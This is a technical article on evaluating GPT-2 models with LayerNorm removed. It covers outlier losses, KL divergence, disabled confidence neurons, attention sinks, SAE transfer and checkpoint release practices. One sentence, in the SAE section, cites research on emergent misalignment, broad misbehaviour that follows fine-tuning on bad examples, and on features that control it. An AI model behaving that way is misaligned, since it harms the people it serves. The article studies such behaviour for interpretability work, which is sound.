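### How large a loss of 0.05 nats is

Heimersheim estimated that removing LayerNorm increased the loss by 0.05 nats, about as much as using a model a fifth smaller, with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, trained with the same amount of compute. (OpenAI originally gave GPT-2 Small's size as 117 million, but most people now count 124 million.)

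The estimate rests on several assumptions. It uses scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. These came from the Chinchilla project, which studied other models on other data, and Heimersheim read the values off graphs that someone else had drawn from them. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so with equal compute the smaller model would train on about 26 per cent more text. The 0.05 figure is the increase in loss on the Pile against the matched control, and the OpenWebText figure of 0.034 would correspond to a smaller reduction in size. Heimersheim calls the estimate rough. It describes only how well the model predicts text, and is not evidence that the modified model works like a smaller one.

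Comparing the fidelity loss with the performance gaps between GPT-2 models gives a sense of its size without a scaling law. On the filtered Pile, the original GPT-2 Large has a loss 0.1043 nats lower than the original Medium. Removing LayerNorm raised Large's loss by 0.0812 nats over the original, or 78 per cent of that lead. By the same measure, Medium lost 38 per cent of its lead over Small, and XL lost 42 per cent of its lead over Large. Most of the increase for Large came from fine-tuning, though, so a gentler training run might avoid much of it.

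Heimersheim accepts that 0.05 nats is a significant loss for a modern language model and doesn't expect companies to remove LayerNorm from the models they deploy. For research on how a model works, a loss of that size may be acceptable if it is spread evenly over the text, but a mean can't show whether it is.

### GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a mean loss of 130.22, far worse than the 10.8 from uniform guessing. But the median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, so the model predicts most tokens almost as well as before.

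Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three sequences out of 10,000. The evaluation covered 10.2 million tokens, or about 1,020 per sequence, so the three contain about 3,060 tokens. Suppose that all the other tokens have an average loss of 2.47, like the control. The average loss on the 3,060 must then be about

$$\frac{10{,}200{,}000\times(130.22-2.47)}{3{,}060}\approx426{,}000\ \text{nats}$$

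Many tokens in those sequences have ordinary losses, so the others must be even higher. The highest reported losses reach 5 million.

Losses this large are possible because nothing limits the logits. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and $c$ is the correct token, the loss is

$$-\log P(c)=\log\sum_t e^{z_t}-z_c$$

The cross-entropy loss on a token is at least the gap between the highest logit and the correct token's logit, and exceeds that gap by at most 10.8. A loss of 426,000 therefore means the correct token's logit is about 426,000 below the highest. In the original model, the final LayerNorm fixes the scale of the last vector, so the unembedding weights limit how large the logits can be. Without LayerNorm, if the vector grows a thousand times longer, the gaps between logits grow roughly a thousand times larger.

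One of the three sequences begins with Go code. Its loss first passes 50 nats at a tab character, then returns to ordinary levels for most of the following lines. At `func init()`, the loss is 11 nats on `init` and about 600,000 on the brackets. After that, the losses stay in the thousands or higher. The other two sequences include a court opinion and a C++ header file. In all three, the first loss above 50 comes right after a line break, at a tab, another line break or a form feed (the character that starts a new page). Baroni and colleagues say that these combinations of tokens were not in the training data, and that the model gives the correct next token an extremely low probability.

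Reporting a range that excludes the most extreme losses, the usual precaution against outliers, would have hidden this failure. Baroni and colleagues report that 99.9 per cent of the modified model's token losses lie between about 0 and 48.6, compared with 0 and 43.0 for the original. If the range excludes equal shares at each end, it omits the highest 0.05 per cent of losses, or 5,100 tokens. The three sequences make up only 0.03 per cent of the data, so all their extreme losses can fall outside the range. The two ranges look similar because neither includes the tokens on which the modified model fails.

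### What filtering removed

To build the filtered set, Baroni and colleagues compared a million samples from the Pile with a million from OpenWebText. They listed the tokens that occurred only in the Pile, then dropped every sequence containing any of them. The most common was the tab, with 4.3 million occurrences, followed by the token for a double line break, the non-breaking space and the carriage return.

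The filter is reasonable because these tokens reflect how someone formatted or cleaned the files, and a model's difficulty with them shows little about how well it predicts English. Most prompts in interpretability research are also short sentences without tabs. But tabs are common in program code, and the modified model is fragile partly because it was fine-tuned on text without them. The filtered results therefore leave out the kind of text on which this alteration is most likely to fail.

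The effect seen in XL also appears in GPT-2 Large. On the unfiltered Pile, Large has a loss of 2.7504 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.6233 for its control and 2.5320 for the original. Its loss exceeds the control's by 0.127 nats, 15 times the difference of 0.0085 on the filtered text. Its perplexity is 24 per cent higher than the original's, and it does worse than the much smaller GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, which has a loss of 2.6579. Baroni and colleagues treat XL as the one exception to models that otherwise perform comparably on every dataset, but Large seems to be an exception too.

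A few extreme tokens could explain Large's result too. An extra 0.127 nats per token over 10.2 million tokens totals 1.3 million nats. Three sequences could account for that total if they averaged about 420 extra nats per token. A moderate increase across all the text containing tabs would give the same mean. The paper gives no percentiles for Large, so readers can't tell which happened. For GPT-2 Small, the increase in loss over the control is smaller on the unfiltered text, at 0.034 nats compared with 0.065.

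A release can report both versions of the dataset and the share of sequences that the filter removed. It can also list the tokens with the highest losses, as Baroni and colleagues did for XL. Their appendix shows the three sequences with a loss for each token, so other researchers can see what triggers the failure.

### Comparing predictions token by token

Even without extreme values, equal losses can hide different predictions, which KL divergence detects. Let $R$ be the true distribution of the next token, $P$ the source model's prediction and $Q$ the modified model's. The expected difference in loss is

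$$L(Q)-L(P)=\sum_t R(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is the same sum with $P(t)$ as the weight instead of $R(t)$. The loss difference weights each token by how often it occurs, so a better prediction on one token can offset a worse one on another. KL divergence weights each token by the source model's own probability, and any departure from the source model's probabilities raises it above 0. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each follow a certain phrase half the time. If the source model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, and the modified model gives the reverse, the loss difference is 0 and the KL divergence is 0.83 nats.

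A lower loss is not evidence of fidelity, because a stand-in for the original model must also reproduce its mistakes. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a lower loss on OpenWebText than the original, so its predictions must have changed on many tokens.

Top-token agreement is a simpler test. It is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\operatorname*{arg\,max}_t P_i(t)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_t Q_i(t)\Big]$$

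The bracket equals 1 when the top tokens match and 0 when they don't. Agreement is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the models are. The table compares agreement with KL divergence for three pairs of predictions over two tokens.

| Source model | Modified model | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.80 | No | 0.83 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | No | 0.0008 |
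| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.01 | Yes | 1.18 |

Agreement counts a trivial change in the second row as a disagreement and a large change in confidence in the third row as perfect agreement. The models without LayerNorm are overconfident, so agreement alone could make them look closer to the originals than they are.

Percentiles of the loss are useful for finding failures, but computing them separately for each model doesn't compare the models on the same tokens. If the original has losses of 1, 2 and 3 on three tokens and the modified model has 3, 1 and 2, every percentile matches although every prediction has changed. Subtracting the original's loss from the modified model's on each token gives +2, −1 and −1. The percentiles of these differences show how many tokens got worse and by how much. Chen and colleagues did a simple version of this check by counting the tokens on which their adapted models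 got worse.

Averaging the loss separately for each domain, such as code, legal documents and conversation, shows where the damage is. If code makes up 5 per cent of a test set and its loss rises by 0.5 nats, while the loss on other text stays the same, the overall mean rises by 0.025. This is the same as GPT-2 XL's increase on the filtered Pile, but a researcher studying how the model handles code would have a much worse model than the mean suggests.

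These tests also need the matched control, because the KL divergence between it and the original model gives a baseline for the modified model. If the divergence from the original is 0.04 nats for the control and 0.05 for the modified model, a change nearly as large would have happened even with LayerNorm kept. Unlike differences in loss, KL divergences aren't additive, so subtracting 0.04 from 0.05 doesn't isolate the effect of removing LayerNorm.

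### What the published releases report

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* covers the tests unevenly:

| Test | Reported for GPT-2 without LayerNorm |
|---|---|
| Mean loss, with original and control | All four sizes on three datasets |
| Loss percentiles | XL and its original, on the unfiltered Pile |
| Percentiles of the difference in loss | No |
| Loss by domain | Only as separate datasets |
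| KL divergence from the original | No |
| Top-token agreement | No |

The ICLR slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* add results on standard benchmarks, which can show whether the models keep their abilities but not whether they give the same answers. Heimersheim had reported mean losses and HellaSwag scores, and found no notable difference in quality between his modified model's generated texts and those of its control. Draye and colleagues include KL divergence in their training objective, but they evaluate the sparse models only by mean loss and benchmark scores.

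Anyone can fill most of these gaps for GPT-2. The original, control and modified models are all on Hugging Face and use the same tokeniser, so their predictions can be compared position by position. Baroni and colleagues estimate that their evaluations and interpretability experiments together used a few GPU-hours.

Storage is a bigger obstacle than compute. GPT-2 predicts a probability for each of 50,257 tokens, so saving the full predictions for 10.2 million positions at 16-bit precision would take about a terabyte per model. It is easier to run the models side by side on each batch, calculate the KL divergence and top-token match at every position, and save only these values and the losses. The calculation should use 32-bit precision because the common 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504. In that format, the logits behind GPT-2 XL's worst predictions would overflow, and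 an evaluation script that skips invalid values would leave out the tokens on which the model fails.

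## Testing whether the original's mechanisms survive

A low KL divergence doesn't show how a modified model makes its predictions. To check whether a mechanism survives, researchers have to find it in both models, intervene on it, and compare the effects. Baroni and colleagues did this with GPT-2's confidence neurons in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and found that the neurons had no effect once LayerNorm was removed.

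### Neurons that kept their weights but lost their effect

A confidence neuron works through the final LayerNorm. Let $x$ be the final residual stream vector without the neuron's contribution, $v$ the contribution, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. With the centring and the learned scale folded away, the logits are

$$\frac{(x+v)\,W_U}{\sigma_{x+v}}\;\approx\;\frac{x\,W_U}{\sigma_{x+v}}$$

because $v$ lies in directions that $W_U$ maps to almost nothing, its effective null space. The neuron drops out of the numerator but still affects the divisor. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are 3 apart, which gives the likelier one a probability of 95 per cent. If the neuron makes $\sigma$ one and a half times as large, the gap shrinks to 2 and the probability falls to 88 per cent. FakeLN divides by a constant, so in a model without LayerNorm the gap stays at 3 whatever the neuron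 does.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a neuron's influence passes through LayerNorm's scale. It calculated this share as $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, where TE is the neuron's total effect on the output and DE is its direct effect, which leaves out the change in scale. If the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect 0.002, LayerNorm carries 80 per cent of the influence. The neurons that wrote most heavily into the null space had the largest share. Stolfo and colleagues found a similar group in LLaMA2 7B, an open model from another family, so a team that removes normalisation from a newer model should expect to disable similar neurons.

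To find the neurons in each version of GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues looked for large output weights $w$ that affect all the logits about equally. They ranked every neuron in the last MLP by

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{|w|}{\operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\dfrac{u_t\cdot w}{|u_t|\,|w|}\right)}$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$. A neuron that pushes every logit by a similar amount has a variance near zero and a high score. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons (numbers 1083, 1108 and 3144) came top in the original, the matched control and the model without LayerNorm.

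Baroni and colleagues then fixed each neuron at its average value and ran the models on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. In the original model, fixing any of the three neurons raised the loss, and fixing neuron 3144 raised it most. Fixing all three together lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by more than 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent, as expected of neurons that adjust confidence without changing the ranking of tokens. In the model without LayerNorm, fixing all three changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

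A comparison of weights would have missed this, because the neurons still had large output weights that pointed into the null space.

Fine-tuning alone had weakened these neurons in the control, possibly in part because the unembedding's null space was slightly smaller than in the original. Baroni and colleagues also suspect their training settings. In the original GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons shifted the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. A finding about confidence neurons in one size of GPT-2 therefore may not hold for another, even when the weights are unmodified.

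### How much confidence changed

Baroni and colleagues began looking at these neurons because their modified models were too sure of themselves. The entropy of a prediction $Q$ is

$$H(Q)=-\sum_t Q(t)\log Q(t)$$

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy of its next-token predictions from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, which is equivalent to going from about 17 equally likely tokens to about 13.

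Greater confidence would be justified if the model were right more often. Expected calibration error tests this by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is correct. If a model gives its top token a probability of 70 per cent on a group of predictions and is right on 66 per cent of them, the error for the group is 0.04. For GPT-2 Medium the average error rose to 0.034. The preprint gives the original's error as 0.0019, which lies outside the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. This is probably a misprint for 0.019, since the original GPT-2 XL has a similar error of 0.022. The error would then have risen by a factor of 1.8, rather than the 18 implied by the printed value.

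The three ablated neurons can explain only part of the fall in entropy. Disabling them in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy by a little over 0.09 nats, roughly a quarter of the total 0.33. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in the control, and its entropy then matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785. But their losses still differed by about 0.06, so the two models were still making different predictions. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without LayerNorm the attention layers and MLPs also have to handle more variable inputs, and become worse at signalling uncertainty.

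The figures for GPT-2 Medium compare the modified model with the original, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning. The figures for GPT-2 XL also include the control. A model with exactly correct probabilities would have an average loss equal to its average entropy, so the amount by which loss exceeds entropy is a rough measure of overconfidence.

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
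|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

Measured by entropy, nearly all of the extra overconfidence is already present in the control, whose entropy is even lower than that of the model without LayerNorm. Calibration error, however, is worse only in the modified model. It is usually calculated using only the top token's probability, while entropy depends on the whole distribution. A team that reports only one of these measures could attribute all or almost none of the change to removing LayerNorm, depending on which it chose.

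### The first token and attention sinks

GPT-2's unusually long first-token vectors disappeared too. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of that vector rises to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The control keeps the long first-token vector, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the loss.

Researchers have linked long first-token vectors to attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Sinks seem to keep the model from mixing too much information between positions. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as a sink if the first token received at least 30 per cent of its attention. The share of such heads fell from 55.3 per cent in the original GPT-2 Medium (95 per cent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 per cent without LayerNorm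 (42.0 to 48.5), or from about 212 to 174 of the model's 384 heads.

The first token's vector shrank to a fraction of its former length, but more than four-fifths of the sinks remained, so long vectors can't be the only thing that maintains them. Even in the original model, length alone doesn't raise the first token's attention score, because LayerNorm rescales every vector before attention is computed. Length may help by keeping the vector's direction stable. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 turns a vector of length 3,600 by less than 2 degrees, but turns one of length 400 by 14 degrees. A model without the long vector would need another way to keep the first token recognisable.

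The change means that about one head in ten is a sink in one model but not the other, or more if some heads changed in the opposite direction. An analyst who excludes sinks as idle heads would therefore exclude a different set of heads in each model. Anything that depends on the length of the first-token vector needs checking in the original from the start.

### When a simplified model matches only on familiar data

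Researchers found these changes because they already knew about the mechanisms. Other changes may go unnoticed if the two models behave alike on the text used to compare them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in small transformers. They simplified part of a trained model and tested the result on familiar and unfamiliar data.

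Friedman and colleagues' main task used strings of correctly matched brackets, such as `([])[]`, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings, and tested whether it could predict the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. The model was perfect on new strings that followed bracket patterns seen in training, nearly perfect on unseen patterns, and about 75 per cent accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Inspection suggested that the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

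Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in ways that interpretability researchers often do:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings, and dropped the rest.
- They sorted the keys and queries from those strings into clusters, then replaced each key or query with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring key, which needs no data.

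With 4 of 32 directions left, the simplified model matched almost all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On unseen patterns, the original still predicted the right bracket, but the simplified model often didn't. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. The familiar strings were shorter than the training strings, so Friedman and colleagues split the unseen patterns by length. The simplified models made errors on the short ones too.

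The number of brackets between a bracket and its partner is always even, and the keys and queries carry a strong signal for whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified model kept that signal but lost some of the finer information about depth, so it often attended to brackets whose depth was off by a multiple of two. The odd-or-even signal was enough on familiar strings, but without the finer information, a simplified model with 8 directions often failed at depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original succeeded.

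The version that put all the attention on one key matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. It was still unfaithful, because an analyst who studied it would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it does.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the first method on larger models, with four layers of four heads each, trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant. The worst case was a head that helps to copy names from earlier in a function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the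 other languages.

The gap didn't appear on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap was absent when a verb appeared in new combinations and only small when the sequences were longer than in training.

These results apply to modified checkpoints with some adjustments. Friedman and colleagues never retrained a model after simplifying it, whereas a team that removes LayerNorm then trains all the weights for hundreds of steps. That training can repair a mismatch on the text it covers, but its loss doesn't penalise mismatches on other text. FakeLN also depends on data because its divisor is an average over OpenWebText, and GPT-2 XL's collapse after tab characters is the same kind of gap. Friedman and colleagues expected larger gaps from simplifying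 a whole circuit than from simplifying one head, and LayerNorm removal alters every layer. But their models were tiny, and some of the shifts did no harm. The experiments are good evidence that a comparison on familiar text is too weak a test, but they don't show how often a given checkpoint will fail on unfamiliar text.

### Traces left by fine-tuning

Another way to look for side effects is to compare the models' activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

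$$\bar\delta_j=\operatorname{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at token position $j$ in the middle layer, and the mean runs over the texts. They used only the first five positions. None of the text was related to the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average difference to be meaningless.

In practice the average difference often revealed the subject. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When Minder and colleagues translated its average difference into tokens, the top token was "Culinary". When they added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake baking instead.

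They tested 33 such models, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model had to work out what each had learned. It identified the general subject or aim in 91 per cent of cases when it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, but in 39 per cent when it could ask 50 questions without seeing the differences.

To find out what the difference does, Minder and colleagues replaced only the part of the activation that lies along $\bar\delta$:

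$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\mathsf T}}{|\bar\delta|^2}$$

If $\bar\delta$ is $(1,0)$, the fine-tuned activation is $(5,2)$ and the base activation is $(1,3)$, the substitution gives $(1,2)$. Minder and colleagues found that this substitution raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. On unrelated text it lowered the loss in two of them, so the trace had been making those models' predictions worse there. They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. The training documents all shared a subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always favouring that subject.

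Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 on the chosen subject weakened it substantially, and when there were equal numbers of each, the investigator no longer reliably found even the subject. But mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. Broad chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace.

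OpenWebText covers a wide range of subjects and resembles GPT-2's own training data, so GPT-2 without LayerNorm probably doesn't have this kind of topical trace. Other modified checkpoints are more at risk, such as the codebook version of Pythia that Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which vary in subject but share a style.

A modified checkpoint may also carry traces of the alteration, which the same subtraction can reveal. It is better to subtract the matched control's activations, because this removes most of what fine-tuning would have changed anyway. Each token position needs to be treated separately. In GPT-2 Medium, the first-token vectors differ in length by about 3,000, which would dominate an average over the first few tokens. Any fine-tuning will produce some difference, so the substitution test is needed to check whether that difference changes predictions.

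### Sparse autoencoders on related models

Transfer between related models is best documented for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply one trained on a base model to a fine-tuned version. If its features still describe the fine-tuned model, the two models must represent many things in similar ways.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tests whether an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B also works on the chat version, for which no public SAEs existed. The researchers replaced activations in both models with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the rise in loss on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. It was 0.8631 nats in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model, a difference of under 3 per cent, and they concluded that the SAE transfers.

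The result shows only that the SAE reconstructs both models about equally badly, since an increase of more than 0.8 nats is severe in either. The test also used web text, on which a chat model behaves most like its base model. And similar reconstruction error doesn't establish that a feature has the same meaning, or the same effect on later layers, in both models.

Interventions are a stronger test of that. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token. The SAE was trained on the base version of GPT-4o with ordinary pretraining documents, then applied to conversations with fine-tuned versions. Some of its features could control emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow set of bad examples. Those features therefore still had causal influence after fine-tuning.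 But researchers picked them because they were useful, so they are little evidence about the rest of the 2.1 million.

A crosscoder addresses the remaining features more directly. It resembles an SAE but trains on two models at once, with a separate output direction for each model. If a feature's direction is close to zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature looks as though it exists only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains why that can be wrong. The usual training penalty is

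$$\sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(|d_j^{\text{base}}|+|d_j^{\text{chat}}|\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and the $d_j$ are its two directions. Each direction adds to the cost, so training can save by shrinking one of them even when the base model has the concept too. The base model may also express the same concept through a different combination of features. The proposed check, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the chat direction that best helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. A multiple near zero suggests that the feature really is specific to the chat model.

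The same tools would work on a modified checkpoint. A team could insert one SAE, trained on the original GPT-2, into the original, the control and the modified model, and compare the added loss. If the SAE adds much more loss in the modified model than in the control, the alteration has changed the representations. The change in first-token vectors would probably raise the error at that position, so the team should report that error separately. Pruning or rounding a model's weights also changes its activations, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) studies SAE transfer to models compressed in such ways.

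### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

A model without LayerNorm starts from the original's weights and trains only briefly. Its heads and neurons, such as the confidence neurons, keep their positions, and the null space of its unembedding is almost the same as the control's. According to earlier research that Minder and colleagues review, fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, strengthens existing circuits, and leaves the weights close to where they started. Some directions that control behaviour also stay the same between base and chat models.

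Patching results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 also offer some evidence that task-relevant information matters at much the same layers and positions in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues describe the models' internals as similar but advise caution because the similarity isn't exact.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Research on ordinary fine-tuning supports transfer from the matched control, which still has all its components, but the modified model has lost one that the original weights depended on, and something has to compensate for the loss. Patching the residual stream is also a coarse test, because two models can represent a name at the same position after the same layer even though different heads put it there.

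Whether the original's mechanisms survive also depends on the type of alteration. Draye and colleagues intended sparse attention to reorganise GPT-2's computation, and the circuit for one copying task has 9 heads in their sparse model, compared with 61 in the original. Most of those 61 heads can't have the same role in the sparse model, so a finding that the nine perform the task alone would be false of the original, even if all nine are among its 61.

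For GPT-2 without LayerNorm, circuits seem most likely to transfer if they move information between ordinary tokens based on the tokens' content. They seem least likely to transfer if they depend on the norm of the residual stream or on the first position. Researchers can test this prediction on any particular circuit.

### A transfer test

The test treats the modified model as a source of predictions about the original. For a circuit of attention heads, it could run as follows:

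1. Find the circuit in the modified model. Before running the original, write down what each intervention should do there, including the ones that should do nothing.
2. Carry out the same interventions in the original on new prompts, with its LayerNorms working normally. Freezing $\sigma$ would hide the effects that the modified model is most likely to have lost.
3. Search for a circuit in the matched control in the same way, with the same effort, and test that in the original as well.
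4. Repeat the interventions on random sets of heads, with the same number from each layer as the circuit has.
5. Run everything again on prompts unlike the ones used in the search, with different wording, lengths or subject matter.

Predictions should be relative to each model's performance. An overconfident model tends to have larger gaps between its logits, so the same damage can look bigger. Suppose disabling a circuit in the modified model reduces the logit gap between the right and wrong names from 4 to 1, a reduction of 75 per cent. If the original's gap is 3, disabling the same circuit should reduce it to 0.75.

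The table gives four invented outcomes. Each percentage is the share of its performance that the original model loses when a researcher disables a circuit in it. The percentage depends on where the circuit came from.

| From the modified model | From the control | Random heads | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78% | 10% | The circuit transfers |
| 30% | 78% | 10% | The alteration changed the mechanism |
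| 30% | 32% | 10% | Fine-tuning changed the mechanism, or the search method is poor |
| 75% | 78% | 70% | Disabling almost any heads breaks the task |

Without the control, nobody could tell the second outcome from the third. Without the random heads, the fourth would look like a success.

A large drop shows that the original depends on those heads, but not that they do what the explanation claims, so some of the predictions should be more specific. If a head supposedly copies the recipient's name, replacing its activation with one from a prompt with another name should make the original more likely to output that other name. Testing on the original also guards against circuits that are artefacts of the search, like the ones Drori found for a nonsense rule, because there is no reason to expect such artefacts to hold in a second model.

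The procedure requires matching parts between the models. This is easy after fine-tuning, because head 5 in layer 3 of the original corresponds to head 5 in layer 3 of the fine-tuned model. A weight-sparse companion has no such correspondence, so it needs bridges to carry an intervention across, as in the quotation-mark steering by Gao and colleagues.

The confidence neurons are a reason to include predictions of no effect, which are easy to skip. An analyst working only with GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm would predict that disabling neuron 3144 makes no difference. In the original model, disabling it raises the loss more than disabling either of the other two confidence neurons.

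## Publishing the checkpoint and its evidence

The transfer test compares three models, so if a release contains only the modified one, other researchers have to train the control themselves. Baroni and colleagues avoided this for GPT-2 without LayerNorm by publishing two Hugging Face repositories for each of the four model sizes. For XL, these are `gpt2-xl_LNFree800`, the modified model, and `gpt2-xl_vanilla800`, its matched control. The 800 in each name is the number of fine-tuning steps.

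### What to put in the repositories

Researchers can run a model with only its weights, but they need other evidence to check how it was produced. The table lists what *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and its linked repositories provide.

| Item | In the GPT-2 release |
|---|---|
| Altered weights and matched control | A repository for each, in all four sizes |
| Source model | Links to the original repositories, but not to exact revisions |
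| Training code | A public repository that covers removal, upload and loading |
| Data | OpenWebText, with a link to a copy already split into GPT-2's tokens |
| Schedule | Removal steps and training settings for every size |
| Seeds | Not among the listed settings |
| Evaluation | A script, the filtered Pile sample of 10,000 sequences and the code that builds it |

Exact revisions matter because a repository's owner can replace its files. Apollo Research offers five versions of the 2024 model under one name, and on 6 September 2024 it changed the default from version 2 to version 4. Someone who ran the same loading code in August and again in October would have loaded two different models. Heimersheim measured their losses on OpenWebText as 3.014 and 3.000. Hugging Face keeps old revisions, so researchers can give the identifier of the one they used.

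In April 2025, Apollo Research's *gpt2_noLN* repository held the weights, two configuration files and a model card, but no tokenizer or licence file. Users had to know that GPT-2's own tokenizer would work. Including a copy of the tokenizer takes up little space and means users don't have to guess which one to use.

A random seed fixes the order of the training data only if the run never stops. In early runs of the 2024 method, each restart from a snapshot replayed the same first batches of OpenWebText, and the early runs seemed to go slightly better than later ones that never reused data. Restarting failed runs is a normal part of removing LayerNorm, so the training log should record every restart and which batches were used after it.

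EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* is a good example of such records. It is an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, made for research on how individual training documents influence a model. The repository includes the exact configuration, the seed, and the loss and learning rate at every step. It also has six checkpoints, one every 291 steps, each with the optimiser's state. Separate repositories hold models retrained on half of the documents, for five seeds.

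Intermediate checkpoints would be useful for LayerNorm removal too. A researcher could compare checkpoints from just before and just after the final LayerNorm is removed, to test whether the confidence neurons lose their effect then or had already lost most of it during fine-tuning. A checkpoint of GPT-2 Small takes up about 0.5 gigabytes, or 1.5 with the optimiser state, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, stores two further numbers for each weight.

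EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance suite is closer in purpose to a modified checkpoint and its control. It has 18 models of 6.9 billion parameters, built to test whether filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data keeps a model from learning it. EleutherAI trained the filtered models and the baseline in the same way, except for the data that the filters removed, and argues that this lets researchers make causal claims about filtering. The LayerNorm controls don't quite meet that standard, because they were trained without the auxiliary loss.

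### How the files represent a missing LayerNorm

The standard GPT-2 software always builds LayerNorm blocks, so Heimersheim kept them and chose settings that cancel their effect. In practice LayerNorm divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ instead of $\sigma$. The constant $\epsilon$ (epsilon) prevents division by zero and is normally 0.00001. According to Apollo Research, the modified model sets it to $10^{12}$. Inside the blocks, the learned scale is $10^6$ and the bias is 0:

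$$10^6\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+10^{12}}}\;\approx\;x-\mu$$

An ordinary LayerNorm divides a vector with a standard deviation of 10 by 10, and one with a standard deviation of 100 by 100. With the large epsilon, the divisors are 1,000,000.00005 and 1,000,000.005, and the scale of a million then restores both vectors to their original size. In 32-bit arithmetic even that small difference disappears, because neighbouring numbers near $10^{12}$ are 65,536 apart, so adding a variance of 10,000 changes nothing. The mean subtraction remains but has no effect, because Heimersheim also folded it into the next layer's weights, along with the fixed divisor.

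If a vector's standard deviation reached a million, the divisor would be 1.41 million and the normalisation would partly return. This could happen on the few sequences where GPT-2 XL's losses run into the millions, and there the packaged model might give different logits from a version with the blocks removed. The scale of a million is also too large for the common 16-bit format, so converting the file to that format turns the scale into infinity and ruins the model.

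The final LayerNorm is an exception. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so folding the last scale into that matrix would also change the embeddings. The unembedding also has no bias to fold the last shift into. Apollo Research therefore left a learned scale and bias in that LayerNorm, which now works as a simple linear layer.

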